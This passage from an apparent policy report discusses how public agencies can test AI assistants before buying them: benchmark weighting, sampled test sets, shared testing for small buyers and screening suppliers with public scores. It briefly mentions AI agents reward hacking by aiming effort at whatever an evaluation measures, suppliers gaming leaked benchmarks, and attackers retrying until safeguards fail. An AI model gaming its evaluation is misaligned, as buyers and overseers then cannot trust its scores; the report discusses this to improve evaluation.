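The weight should be close to the value w when improvement is easy and measurement is precise, and much lower when noise dominates. If rs equals x, the weight should be half of w.

The formula gives a leaked benchmark almost no weight. Its score is very easy to raise by memorising answers, but raising it that way has almost no value, so w is near zero. The agency can apply the same reasoning to Clause A. A public coding score might be precise and easy to improve, but it shouldn't count for much in the decision if better coding does little to improve benefits letters.

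Most benchmarks weight every question equally. Haupt and colleagues examined a popular collection of multiple-choice benchmarks, measuring value by what 1,500 workers wanted from AI at work. They found that the questions seldom concerned activities that workers wanted AI to improve, and that maths questions did particularly badly. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out consumers, students and safety, and they estimated ease of improvement and noise on small models. A different measure of value could give quite different weights.

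*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI agents, which may also put their effort into whatever the evaluation measures. If they do, the agency has to consider both the supplier's incentives and the assistant's incentives during training.

### Where Clause B is hard to use

A developer releasing a general model has no single population to sample. The same model may write benefits letters, repair software and help with homework, in proportions that nobody knows before release. The developer could sample conversations with its previous model, if users agreed, but a more capable model attracts new uses. A more modest solution is to write a separate clause for each important use and claim nothing about the others. A model might then qualify for drafting letters that a caseworker reads first, but not for sending them unread. Researchers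 at Princeton University make this distinction and point out that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but not when nobody does.

Random sampling is even less useful for testing dangerous abilities. Attackers keep trying until something works, so a model that refuses 99% of randomly sampled requests may still be easy to misuse. For decisions like OpenAI's rating of Astra, developers will still need expert judgement and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

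Small buyers have a population to test on but may not have the staff to do it. A charity that sends 60 letters a year would need all of them for the smallest test in the table. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* suggests a shorter list of checks for small purchases, including security documents, guaranteed uptime and clear costs. These checks are sensible, but none would reveal that 12% of the letters were wrong.

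Small agencies could share the work. Ten agencies that send similar letters could contribute 13 cases each and run the 124-case test together, although the result would describe their combined letters, not any one agency's. They would also need new cases for the next test, or their shared sample would become another known test set. TAIRC suggests joint evaluation facilities, carefully managed pilots or a narrower use of the system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft four-stage method for buyers that want to design their own test. Agencies could also reuse each other's contract terms, but TAIRC cites a US government audit of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, which found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from the purchases.

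The way staff use the assistant also changes after purchase. Staff who bought it for routine renewals may start giving it appeals, which the population in Clause B does not include. The clause should therefore bar new kinds of letter until the assistant has passed a test on them. The weekly checks would catch a gradual change in the mix of cases, as long as staff sample from everything the assistant writes, not just the kinds of letter in the contract.

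### Public scores as a first screen

Public scores can help the agency decide which suppliers to test. NIST says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes automated tests as valuable for screening alongside periodic human review.

Suppose 22 suppliers apply, two with assistants that are 98% accurate and 20 with assistants that are just under 95% accurate. If all of them take the 124-case test, caseworkers have to mark 2,728 letters, which takes about 227 hours at five minutes each. On average, about one weak assistant and one good one will pass. If the agency first uses public scores to remove 15 of the weak assistants, marking takes about 72 hours, and the expected number of weak assistants that pass falls to 0.25. Screening saves money and makes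 a pass on the agency's own test more convincing.

A screen also weakens the incentive to cheat. A supplier that has memorised the benchmark wins the contract under Clause A, but if Clause B follows the screen, it only advances to a test that it will probably fail. Some suppliers would still cheat to get on the shortlist, and each of them might take a place from an honest competitor.

The agency can't correct a mistaken rejection, because it never tests the suppliers it screens out. It should set a low minimum score, use several benchmarks that resemble its work and ignore gaps of 2 or 3 points. It could also announce that one place on the shortlist will go to a supplier drawn at random from those that missed the minimum. Over several purchases, these suppliers' results would show whether the screen was excluding good assistants.
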